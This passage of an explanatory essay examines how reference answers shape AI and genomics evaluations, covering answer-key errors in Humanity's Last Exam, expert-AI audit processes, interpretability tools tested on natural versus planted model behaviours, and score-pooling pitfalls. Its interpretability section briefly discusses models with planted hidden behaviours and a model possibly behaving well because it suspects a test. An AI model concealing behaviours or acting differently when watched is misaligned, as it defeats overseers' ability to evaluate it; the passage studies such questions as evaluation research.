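Hansen and colleagues compared the new sequence with the older benchmark in the regions that both cover reliably. Discrepancies fell from 5,972 in the first draft to 219 in the final version. Agreement with the older benchmark was a sign of progress at first, as agreement with touch was for early thermometers. But the team concluded that nearly all of the remaining 219 discrepancies were errors in the older benchmark.

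They report inspecting 20 random cases outside long duplicated stretches of DNA. Two were errors in the new sequence, and one was a position where HG002's cells may differ from each other. With two errors in 20, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%, so the new sequence could be wrong in a few dozen of the 219 cases. The duplicated stretches contained another 1,015 differences. They inspected 20 of these too and concluded that the older benchmark should have excluded such regions, because fragments from them could not be reliably lined up with the standard sequence.

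The case for the new benchmark rests on these 40 inspections and on the team's explanation of why the older one failed where it did. The older method required lining fragments up with a standard sequence, and the errors cluster where that is hardest to do. A new standard can correct an old one in this way without anyone having access to the truth. The example also shows that one constructed reference can be more accurate than another, since both benchmarks record the letters at the same positions in the same man's DNA, and the evidence favours the new one.

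Even what counts as HG002's genome depends partly on human choices. The cells in the laboratory have changed over time, and at 85 known positions a minority of them carry a different letter. The benchmark is meant to represent the majority version in one particular batch of DNA, and Hansen and colleagues say the benchmark should change if a new batch replaces this one.

The regress also remains. Hansen and colleagues write that benchmarking suffers from a "bootstrapping problem", because it is hard to validate newly completed regions that only some technologies can read. Comparing the two benchmarks also can't reveal errors they share. Both projects used sequencing data from Genome in a Bottle, so an error in those data could appear in both benchmarks.

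The new benchmark also covers much that the older ones left out. The team used it to find 66,544 errors in a well-known assembly from 2022. Only 30,505 of these were in regions where a list of variants could have revealed them, even an updated list derived from the new sequence. The team also reconstructed HG002's genome from DeepVariant's calls. The result had one error in roughly every 3,000 to 10,000 letters, depending on the settings, compared with about one in 126,000 for the best earlier assembly they tested. This is consistent with an F1 of 0.999, because F1 counts only variants in the regions that a benchmark covers.

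### The disputed key of Humanity's Last Exam

The answer keys of AI benchmarks contain errors too, as Zhang and Li found when they had to drop four single-cell questions. The best-known dispute concerns Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that contributors first tried each question on leading AI models, and human experts reviewed only the questions that the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions.

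This filter makes the questions harder, but it also raises the share with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong and the question stays in. Suppose contributors write 2,000 questions and 100 have a wrong key. The models correctly answer 80% of the 1,900 sound questions, so the filter removes those and leaves 380. On 5 of the 100 faulty questions, the models give the same wrong answer as the key, so the filter removes those and leaves 95. The share of faulty questions has risen from 5% to 20% before any human reviewer sees them.

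The reviewers may have missed many of these. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. An AI agent searched the scientific literature, and human experts also assessed the answers. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

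The organisers then ran their own check and revised their preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They put the rate at 18% for a similar group of subjects, or 25% when they counted disagreements in a way closer to FutureHouse's. Much of the dispute is about what counts as an error. An expert's disagreement doesn't prove the key wrong, and neither does a published paper that contradicts it, since papers can be wrong and can contradict each other.

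In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole benchmark. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several AI models attempted each question eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. The team kept 668 questions unchanged. Two independent groups of experts proposed repairs for the faulty ones, and the team certified 1,143 revised questions but could not settle the remaining 689.

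It would be a mistake to conclude that 1,143 answers were wrong. Some revisions corrected only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect a model's score. The published scores give a better idea of how many revisions did. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 percentage points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by 9.95 points overall. If nothing else affected its score, the changed questions made up 9.95 ÷ 38.0, or about 26%, of the test. The same calculation gives 24% to 29% for the other six models in the results table. (All these scores exclude questions with images.)

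One of the corrections concerned a method of speeding up a language model in which one model drafts words and another accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the second model accepts a draft if both models are the same. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. The revised answer is exactly 100%, which follows from the mathematics. The original answer may well be correct for real hardware, so revising it also meant treating the question as one about the mathematics alone.

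The revisions raised overall accuracy by 8 to 12 points but did not change the ranking of the seven models, except to break a tie. Zhai and colleagues treat the higher scores as a sign that errors in the answer key had lowered the models' scores. That is plausible, but scores would also rise if the revisers had adopted mistakes that the models share, which could have happened because AI models helped find faults and suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. Some of the team work on Alibaba's Qwen models, though the Qwen model in the table gained no more than most of the others.

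### Letting AI challenge the key

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, a project by researchers at Amazon and two universities, built a process for revising a key continually. It covers claims in the long reports that AI agents write after searching the scientific literature. Checking one such claim can take hours, and few people have the right expertise. The process, called *Audit-then-Score*, works like this:

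1. An expert labels each claim as supported, inconclusive or contradicted, and gives reasons.
2. An AI checks the same claims. Where it disagrees with the key, it has to submit its evidence.
3. An auditor compares the two arguments and changes the key if the AI's is stronger.
4. The AI receives its score against the revised key.

To test whether this improves the key, Huang and colleagues applied Franklin's calibration to people by hiding claims with known answers among the real ones. Of the 143 hidden claims in the test set, 120 contained an error the researchers had inserted, and the other 23 were narrow claims they had checked against the cited source.

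The experts were PhD-level specialists who had published in the relevant field. Working alone, they labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They missed many errors, but this figure doesn't describe their accuracy on an ordinary report, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims were false. Anyone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. If the experts recognised all 23 true claims, they caught 64 of the 120 false ones, or 53%. At the same rates, they would be right on about 87% of the benchmark's other claims, of which 27% were unsupported.

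Over three rounds of auditing, with a stronger AI each time, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9%. The three rounds took only about a third of the experts' total time. Some of the improvement may have come from the experts checking the claims again, regardless of what the AI said. Planted errors may also be easier to settle than natural ones, so the answer key's accuracy on the remaining claims is less certain.

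### Errors that an audit of disagreements can't find

Huang and colleagues report how the experts' answers changed after they saw an AI's argument. Converted into numbers of claims, their percentages match the first round of auditing:

| Expert alone | AI | Expert after the audit | Hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
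| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

The audit corrected 32 of the 40 errors where the AI was right and the expert was wrong, but none of the 16 where both were wrong, because the process sends only disagreements to the auditor. Huang and colleagues could count these 16 errors only because they already knew the answers to the hidden claims.

A different AI can expose some of these errors by disagreeing where the first one did not. After the third round, only 13 hidden claims were still wrong, so at least three of the 16 shared errors had been corrected. But all three AIs ran on models from OpenAI, so errors common to those models could remain after every round.

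Huang and colleagues plan to use AI auditors for most future updates, which creates a further risk that the key will come to reflect the tendencies of the AIs that revise it. They intend to start an audit only when a new AI does better than the current key on the hidden claims, and to bring experts back once more than 5% of the labels have changed. These safeguards will stop working if the key labels all the hidden claims correctly but still mislabels some ordinary ones.

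Auditing only the disagreements also inflates scores, as in the discrepancy analysis described earlier, because it can raise a score but never lower it. Huang and colleagues tested their own fact-checking AI on SciFact, an older benchmark of scientific claims, where it agreed with the answer key 84.6% of the time. They then reviewed the disagreements, decided that many were faults in the benchmark, and raised the estimated accuracy to 94.7%. On another benchmark, the same kind of audit raised the figure from 82.0% to 93.0%.

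An audit of only the claims where an AI disagrees with the answer key misses the errors they share, but checking a random sample of the agreements can show roughly how many there are. Suppose an AI agrees with the key on 846 of 1,000 claims, and an audit of the other 154 finds that the AI was right on 101. Its accuracy appears to be 94.7%. Careful reviewers who haven't seen either answer then check 100 of the agreements, chosen at random, and find that 4 are wrong. That suggests about 34 shared errors in all, which lowers the estimate to 91.3%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 94%, entirely below the original 94.7%.

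## Whether one kind of reference answer can stand in for another

Evaluators often have to use whichever reference they can get. A laboratory without enough biopsies might test its tumour detector on artificial nodules instead, and a benchmark might combine answers from experts, simulations and language models. Both practices rely on an argument that people seldom spell out:

1. Each kind of reference supplies correct answers.
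2. A score against correct answers measures how well a system does the task, wherever the answers came from.
3. Scores against different kinds therefore measure the same ability, so evaluators can compare or average them.

This reasoning works for many physical measurements. For example, two accurate thermometers of different types should give the same reading in the same bath. But both premises are often false in AI evaluations.

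Some kinds of reference answer are more accurate than others. A perfect detector would score 100% on scans of a phantom (a test object with known contents), but 95% against the answers of a panel of radiologists who are wrong on 5% of scans.

Wrong reference answers also affect some measures more than others. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US guidance on benchmarks, reports that errors in a customer-service benchmark particularly distorted *calibration*, which is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. Suppose an agent gives every answer with 99% confidence and is right on 99 of 100 questions. If the reference answers to five of those 99 are wrong, the agent's measured accuracy falls from 99% to 94%, but its Brier score gets about six times worse, rising from 0.010 to 0.059.

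Even if every reference answer is correct, the score depends on the mix of cases, as it did with the errors planted in psychology papers. If large nodules are more common in a phantom test than large tumours are among a hospital's patients, the evaluator could correct for this by reweighting the sizes, as long as the detector finds artificial nodules as well as it finds tumours of the same size. But reweighting can't show how often the detector mistakes branching vessels for nodules if the phantom has no such vessels.

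### Ranking, difference and score

Someone who replaces one kind of reference with another may be assuming more or less about how the scores correspond. Suppose two systems score 70% and 80% against the reference that the evaluator can afford:

| What carries over | Possible scores against the other reference | What the evaluator can decide |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking | 40% and 45% | Which system is better |
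| The size of the difference | 50% and 60% | Whether the better system is worth its extra cost |
| The score itself | 70% and 80% | Whether either system meets a fixed standard |

Each row assumes everything in the rows above it. Hickok's simulated robot arm ranked five policies correctly but got the gaps between them and their success rates wrong, so it supported only the top row. In the genome benchmarks, changing the reference changed even which program ranked first, although the top programs were nearly tied.

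### Behaviours that nobody planted

Interpretability tools examine a model's internal workings. Developers often test these tools on model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted behaviours. They hope that a tool that helps an auditor find planted behaviours will also help explain natural ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested three tools on natural behaviours.

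They found the behaviours with an automated pipeline called CHIVE:

1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviours that occur in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. For each one, it writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt to test possible causes, usually in 10 to 15 experiments, and collects 30 new responses each time. Another model answers the yes-or-no question for every response.
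4. A judge checks how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, when the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b` without changing the arithmetic, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused it.

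Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a given edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped those in between. The gap reduces labelling errors caused by chance. An edit with no effect on a behaviour that occurs half the time would move the measured rate by 50 points only about once in 7,000 experiments. The "false" labels are less reliable, because an edit that raised the true rate from 50% to 80% would appear to change it by 15 points or less about one time in ten.

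The agent's explanations were not used as ground truth because they may be incomplete. The labels instead record what certain edits do, so they are only a partial reference for why the model behaved as it did.

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

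- An activation oracle answers questions about the target model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into components, each with a short label.

All three had helped auditors in earlier games with planted behaviours, although tools that examine a model's internals made audits of AuditBench's hardest models slightly less successful. The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors, using 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score below is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

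| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. The tools also did not help with a second target model, or when Claude Fable 5 adjusted the prompts and settings overnight.

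The tools usually described both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but seldom the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims. Its descriptions could also mislead the predictor. In one case, Gemma had to call a tool for the streaming site Twitch and chose the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had leaned towards the right answer.

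### Other explanations for the missing benefit

The two tests involve different tasks, so planting may not explain the contrast. In a typical auditing game, the auditor has to discover what a model is hiding. Here the predictor already knows the behaviour and a possible cause, and only has to judge whether changing that cause would affect the behaviour. A tool could be good at suggesting explanations but poor at choosing between them.

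Karvonen and colleagues reply that suggestions are easy to get. They took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In every case, each model named the published cause in its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. That result is a good reason to want tools that can choose between explanations, but it doesn't make the two tests comparable.

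The predictor also starts with more information than most auditors. The prompt already contains the suspected cause, so a tool that reports it adds nothing new, whereas a planted behaviour may leave no trace in an ordinary conversation. Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor use tools that read the model's internals but not tools that alter activations, because altering them would come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

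Another limitation is that they tested only natural behaviours with a concrete cause that somebody could change by editing the prompt. Removing their quality filters didn't affect the result, but every claim still concerned a prompt edit. Developers most want interpretability tools for questions that no such edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test without saying so.

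A cleaner experiment would have auditors search for unknown behaviours and predict the effects of prompt edits, doing both tasks on ordinary models and on models with planted behaviours. If the tools helped with both tasks on the models with planted behaviours and with neither on the ordinary ones, planting would probably explain the difference in results. If they helped auditors find behaviours in both kinds of model but not predict the effects of edits in either, the difference would probably come from the task.

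A tool that succeeds on model organisms may not help explain an ordinary model's behaviour.

Transfer in the other direction was more successful. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on claims about its own natural behaviours, then tested it on planted hints, such as a user's opinion about who was at fault in a quarrel. The model had to predict whether removing the hint would change its answer. Before training it always answered yes, which was right half the time. After training it was right about 86% of the time on the opinion hints and 65% on hints in multiple-choice questions. The training data covered many more types of cause than the hints did, which may be why the skill carried over.

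### A gain of 35 points and a gain of 2

Karvonen and colleagues cite Hase and Potts (2026), *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, as further evidence that planted hints can make results look too good. Hase and Potts trained models to write reasoning that helps another model predict how the trained model would answer a changed question. When the change was to remove a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion, the training raised the score by 35 points. When a language model wrote more varied changes, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most, the gain was 2 points.

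However, these are gains on different scales. The 2 points are accuracy, while the 35 points are a measure called G-mean:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

Suppose a cue influences 20% of a model's answers. The simulator detects 25% of these before training and 81% afterwards, and never raises a false alarm. G-mean rises 40 points, from 50% to 90%, but accuracy rises 11 points, from 85% to 96%. The choice of measure could therefore explain much of a gap like 35 against 2.

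Hase and Potts also trained separate models for the two settings. For the varied changes, they selected questions on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer, so that the simulator had to rely on the model's reasoning. Because of these differences, the study shows only that the method had a large effect in one setting and a small one in the other, and the ratio between the two gains has no clear meaning. Hase and Potts report no transfer between the settings.

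A fairer comparison in the same paper is between two types of planted cue. For a Qwen model, G-mean rose from 34% to 72% on cues that favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues that counted against one. Both tests used constructed references and the same measure, so even two references of the same kind can give very different results for a method.

### Benchmarks with several kinds of reference

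Some benchmarks combine different kinds of reference answer in one set of results. *TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 403 earth-science tasks of three types. In the first type, the reference answers come from running tools directly on data. In the second, they come from simulators, such as a model of how crops respond to water. In the third, agents reconstruct quantities published in scientific documents. The annotators kept "document truth" separate from "execution truth" by using the published quantities to check results, not to fill them in.

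The headline scores nevertheless pool all three types. The highest score for answers within an acceptable margin of error was 22.9%, by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nguyen and colleagues found that the simulator tasks were especially hard for the models, so a version of the test with more of them would probably give the same model a lower score. The low scores on simulator tasks don't show that simulated references are stricter, because the tasks themselves also differ from the others.

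Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, asked agents to write software for seven stages of a study of fly behaviour. For stages with labelled data, such as tracking the flies' bodies, they scored both the agent's software and a scientist's published solution against the labels. The agent passed if its software did nearly as well as the scientist's, or better. For stages without labels, such as converting the flies' paths to a common coordinate system, the software's output had to nearly match that of the scientist's solution.

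The meaning of a "pass" therefore depends on the kind of reference. An agent that improves on the scientist's method passes when labels exist, but may fail when the scientist's output is the reference. This matters in practice because preparing the tasks exposed bugs in the scientists' code that had survived peer review. Horstmann and colleagues suggest measuring how much two scientists' solutions differ to set the tolerance, though they did not do so. This would make the tolerance less arbitrary, but would not reveal a mistake that both scientists made.

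The mixture has a clearer effect on a code-quality benchmark that Wahi (2026) describes in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*. Senior engineers scored 15 directories of code on a five-point scale. Wahi then tuned a language model until its scores were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, and used it to score 39 more directories. Wahi warns that results on most of the benchmark measure agreement with this model, not directly with people.

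Suppose the model's average error is also 0.3 on the 39 directories that the engineers didn't score, though it could well be larger because Wahi tuned the model on the other 15. A judge that gives every directory the score the engineers would give it has no error on the 15 and an apparent error of 0.3 on the 39, an average of 0.22 across the benchmark. A judge that copies the model has an error of 0.3 on the 15 and none on the 39, an average of 0.08, so it looks much better than the judge that matches the engineers perfectly.

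### When an average reverses the ranking

Averaging can favour the wrong system even when every reference answer is correct. Suppose a hospital tests two detectors on equal numbers of artificial nodules and confirmed tumours:

| | Artificial nodules found | Confirmed tumours found | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 80% | 85% | 82.5% |
| Detector B | 98% | 78% | 88% |

Detector A is better on tumours, which are what the hospital cares about, but B has the higher average because its 18-point lead on artificial nodules outweighs A's 7-point lead on tumours. A would come first only if tumours made up more than 72% of the test. The ranking therefore depends on the proportions of tumours and artificial nodules, which may have been chosen more for cost than for importance.

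A pooled score can also contradict both of its parts if the systems face different mixtures of cases:

| | Artificial nodules | Confirmed tumours | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector C | 95 of 100 (95%) | 675 of 900 (75%) | 77% |
| Detector D | 828 of 900 (92%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 90% |

C is better on both kinds of case, but D's pooled score is 13 points higher because D was tested mostly on artificial nodules, which are easier. This is Simpson's paradox, and it could happen on a leaderboard where developers choose which parts of a benchmark to run. Giving every system the same cases prevents this reversal, but not the one between A and B.

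### Combining kinds with different weaknesses

Using more than one kind of reference is still worthwhile, despite the problems with averaging. A detector that relies on the unnaturally sharp edges of artificial nodules should do worse on real patients. One that has learned a panel's mistakes gains nothing from them on nodules that the evaluator placed. If a detector does well on both tests, neither flaw can explain all of its success. This is stronger evidence than a very high score on one test, provided that the tests don't share a weakness, such as containing only large nodules.

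One kind of reference can also help correct another. Suppose a panel of radiologists finds 30 faint tumours in a set of scans, but nobody knows how many it missed. To estimate this, the evaluator inserts artificial faint tumours into the same scans, and the panel finds 60% of them. If real tumours are equally hard to find, the scans contain about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 real tumours, so the panel missed about 20.

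A detector that finds 27 of the panel's 30 tumours appears to have a sensitivity of 90%. If there are 20 more tumours that the panel missed, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, depending on how many of those it finds. The artificial nodules make it possible to estimate this uncertainty, but they don't identify the missed tumours.

### Testing whether scores carry over

The most direct way to find out whether one kind can replace another is an *overlap test*, in which evaluators score the same systems against both. Suppose four detectors get these results:

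| Detector | Artificial nodules found | Confirmed tumours found |
|---|---|---|
| E | 60% | 50% |
| F | 70% | 55% |
| G | 80% | 60% |
| H | 90% | 65% |

The ranking carries over, but each 10-point difference on nodules corresponds to only 5 points on tumours, and the scores themselves differ by 10 to 25 points. The results follow a simple rule:

tumours found = 20% + 0.5 × nodules found

The rule predicts that a fifth detector that scores 85% on nodules will find 62.5% of tumours. If it has a new design and finds only 45%, the rule may hold only for the older designs. Evaluators therefore need to include systems of different types and repeat the test as new ones appear. Four systems are also too few to be sure of the ranking, because two unrelated sets of scores would put them in the same order by chance one time in 24.

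In this example, both the cases and the source of the reference answers change. To isolate the effect of the reference, evaluators can score the same outputs on the same cases against two sets of answers. Wahi could tune the labelling model on ten of the engineers' 15 directories, then compare judges against both the engineers' and the model's scores on the other five. Five directories would give only a rough result.

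TerraBench also allows this comparison, since it scores each attempt partly by how closely the agent's tool calls match a recorded workflow, and separately by how close its answers are to the recorded ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 beat GPT-5.5 on tool use (48.1 against 45.0), but fewer of its answers were within tolerance (15.2% against 21.0%). Someone who used the tool-use score to choose the model with more accurate answers would therefore have chosen the wrong one. This isn't a fault in the benchmark, because the two scores are meant to measure different things.

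An overlap test needs some answers of the kind the evaluator wants to replace. There may be none for a question such as whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat their prompt-edit test as a proxy. They argue that a tool's failure on questions with checkable answers is a bad sign for harder ones, and that success would justify somewhat more trust. This reasoning is sound when both kinds of question require the tool to identify causes, but weaker if the harder question depends on something the prompt edits don't test.

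### What evaluators should report

Readers can judge whether scores are comparable only if they know where the reference answers came from. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes a 27-question form for documenting an evaluation, including the source of its reference answers, how the evaluators validated the test, and its known limitations. The paper also lists the weaknesses of different sources. For example, human annotators vary, simulations may oversimplify, and answers from a language model can make an evaluation circular. One way it suggests to validate a new test is to check whether its scores correlate with those of an established one, which is a form of overlap test.

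Their example card for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, shows why one label may not be enough. The card lists the source of the reference outputs as "human annotated", but it also states that GPT-4 decides which of two responses is better and agrees with human preferences 80% of the time. A reader who saw only the source label could think people had decided the results.

The US standards agency NIST published draft guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guidance is voluntary and covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's comment, it recommends that evaluators define their objectives, consider reporting results for individual items as well as totals, and qualify their claims. The draft also calls releasing transcripts an "emerging practice".

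*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. It recommends that evaluators record whether a benchmark directly measures the ability they want to know about, measures something conceptually related, or predicts a later outcome. Someone who uses artificial nodules to predict performance on patients would have to say so. The document also advises checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

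Item-level results are especially useful for benchmarks that mix kinds of reference answer, if they also show how the evaluator obtained each one. A pooled score of 80% on equal numbers of simulated and expert-labelled cases could mean 80% on each kind, or 100% on the simulated cases and 60% on the expert-labelled ones. With item-level results, readers can calculate the two scores separately and decide which matters for their purpose.
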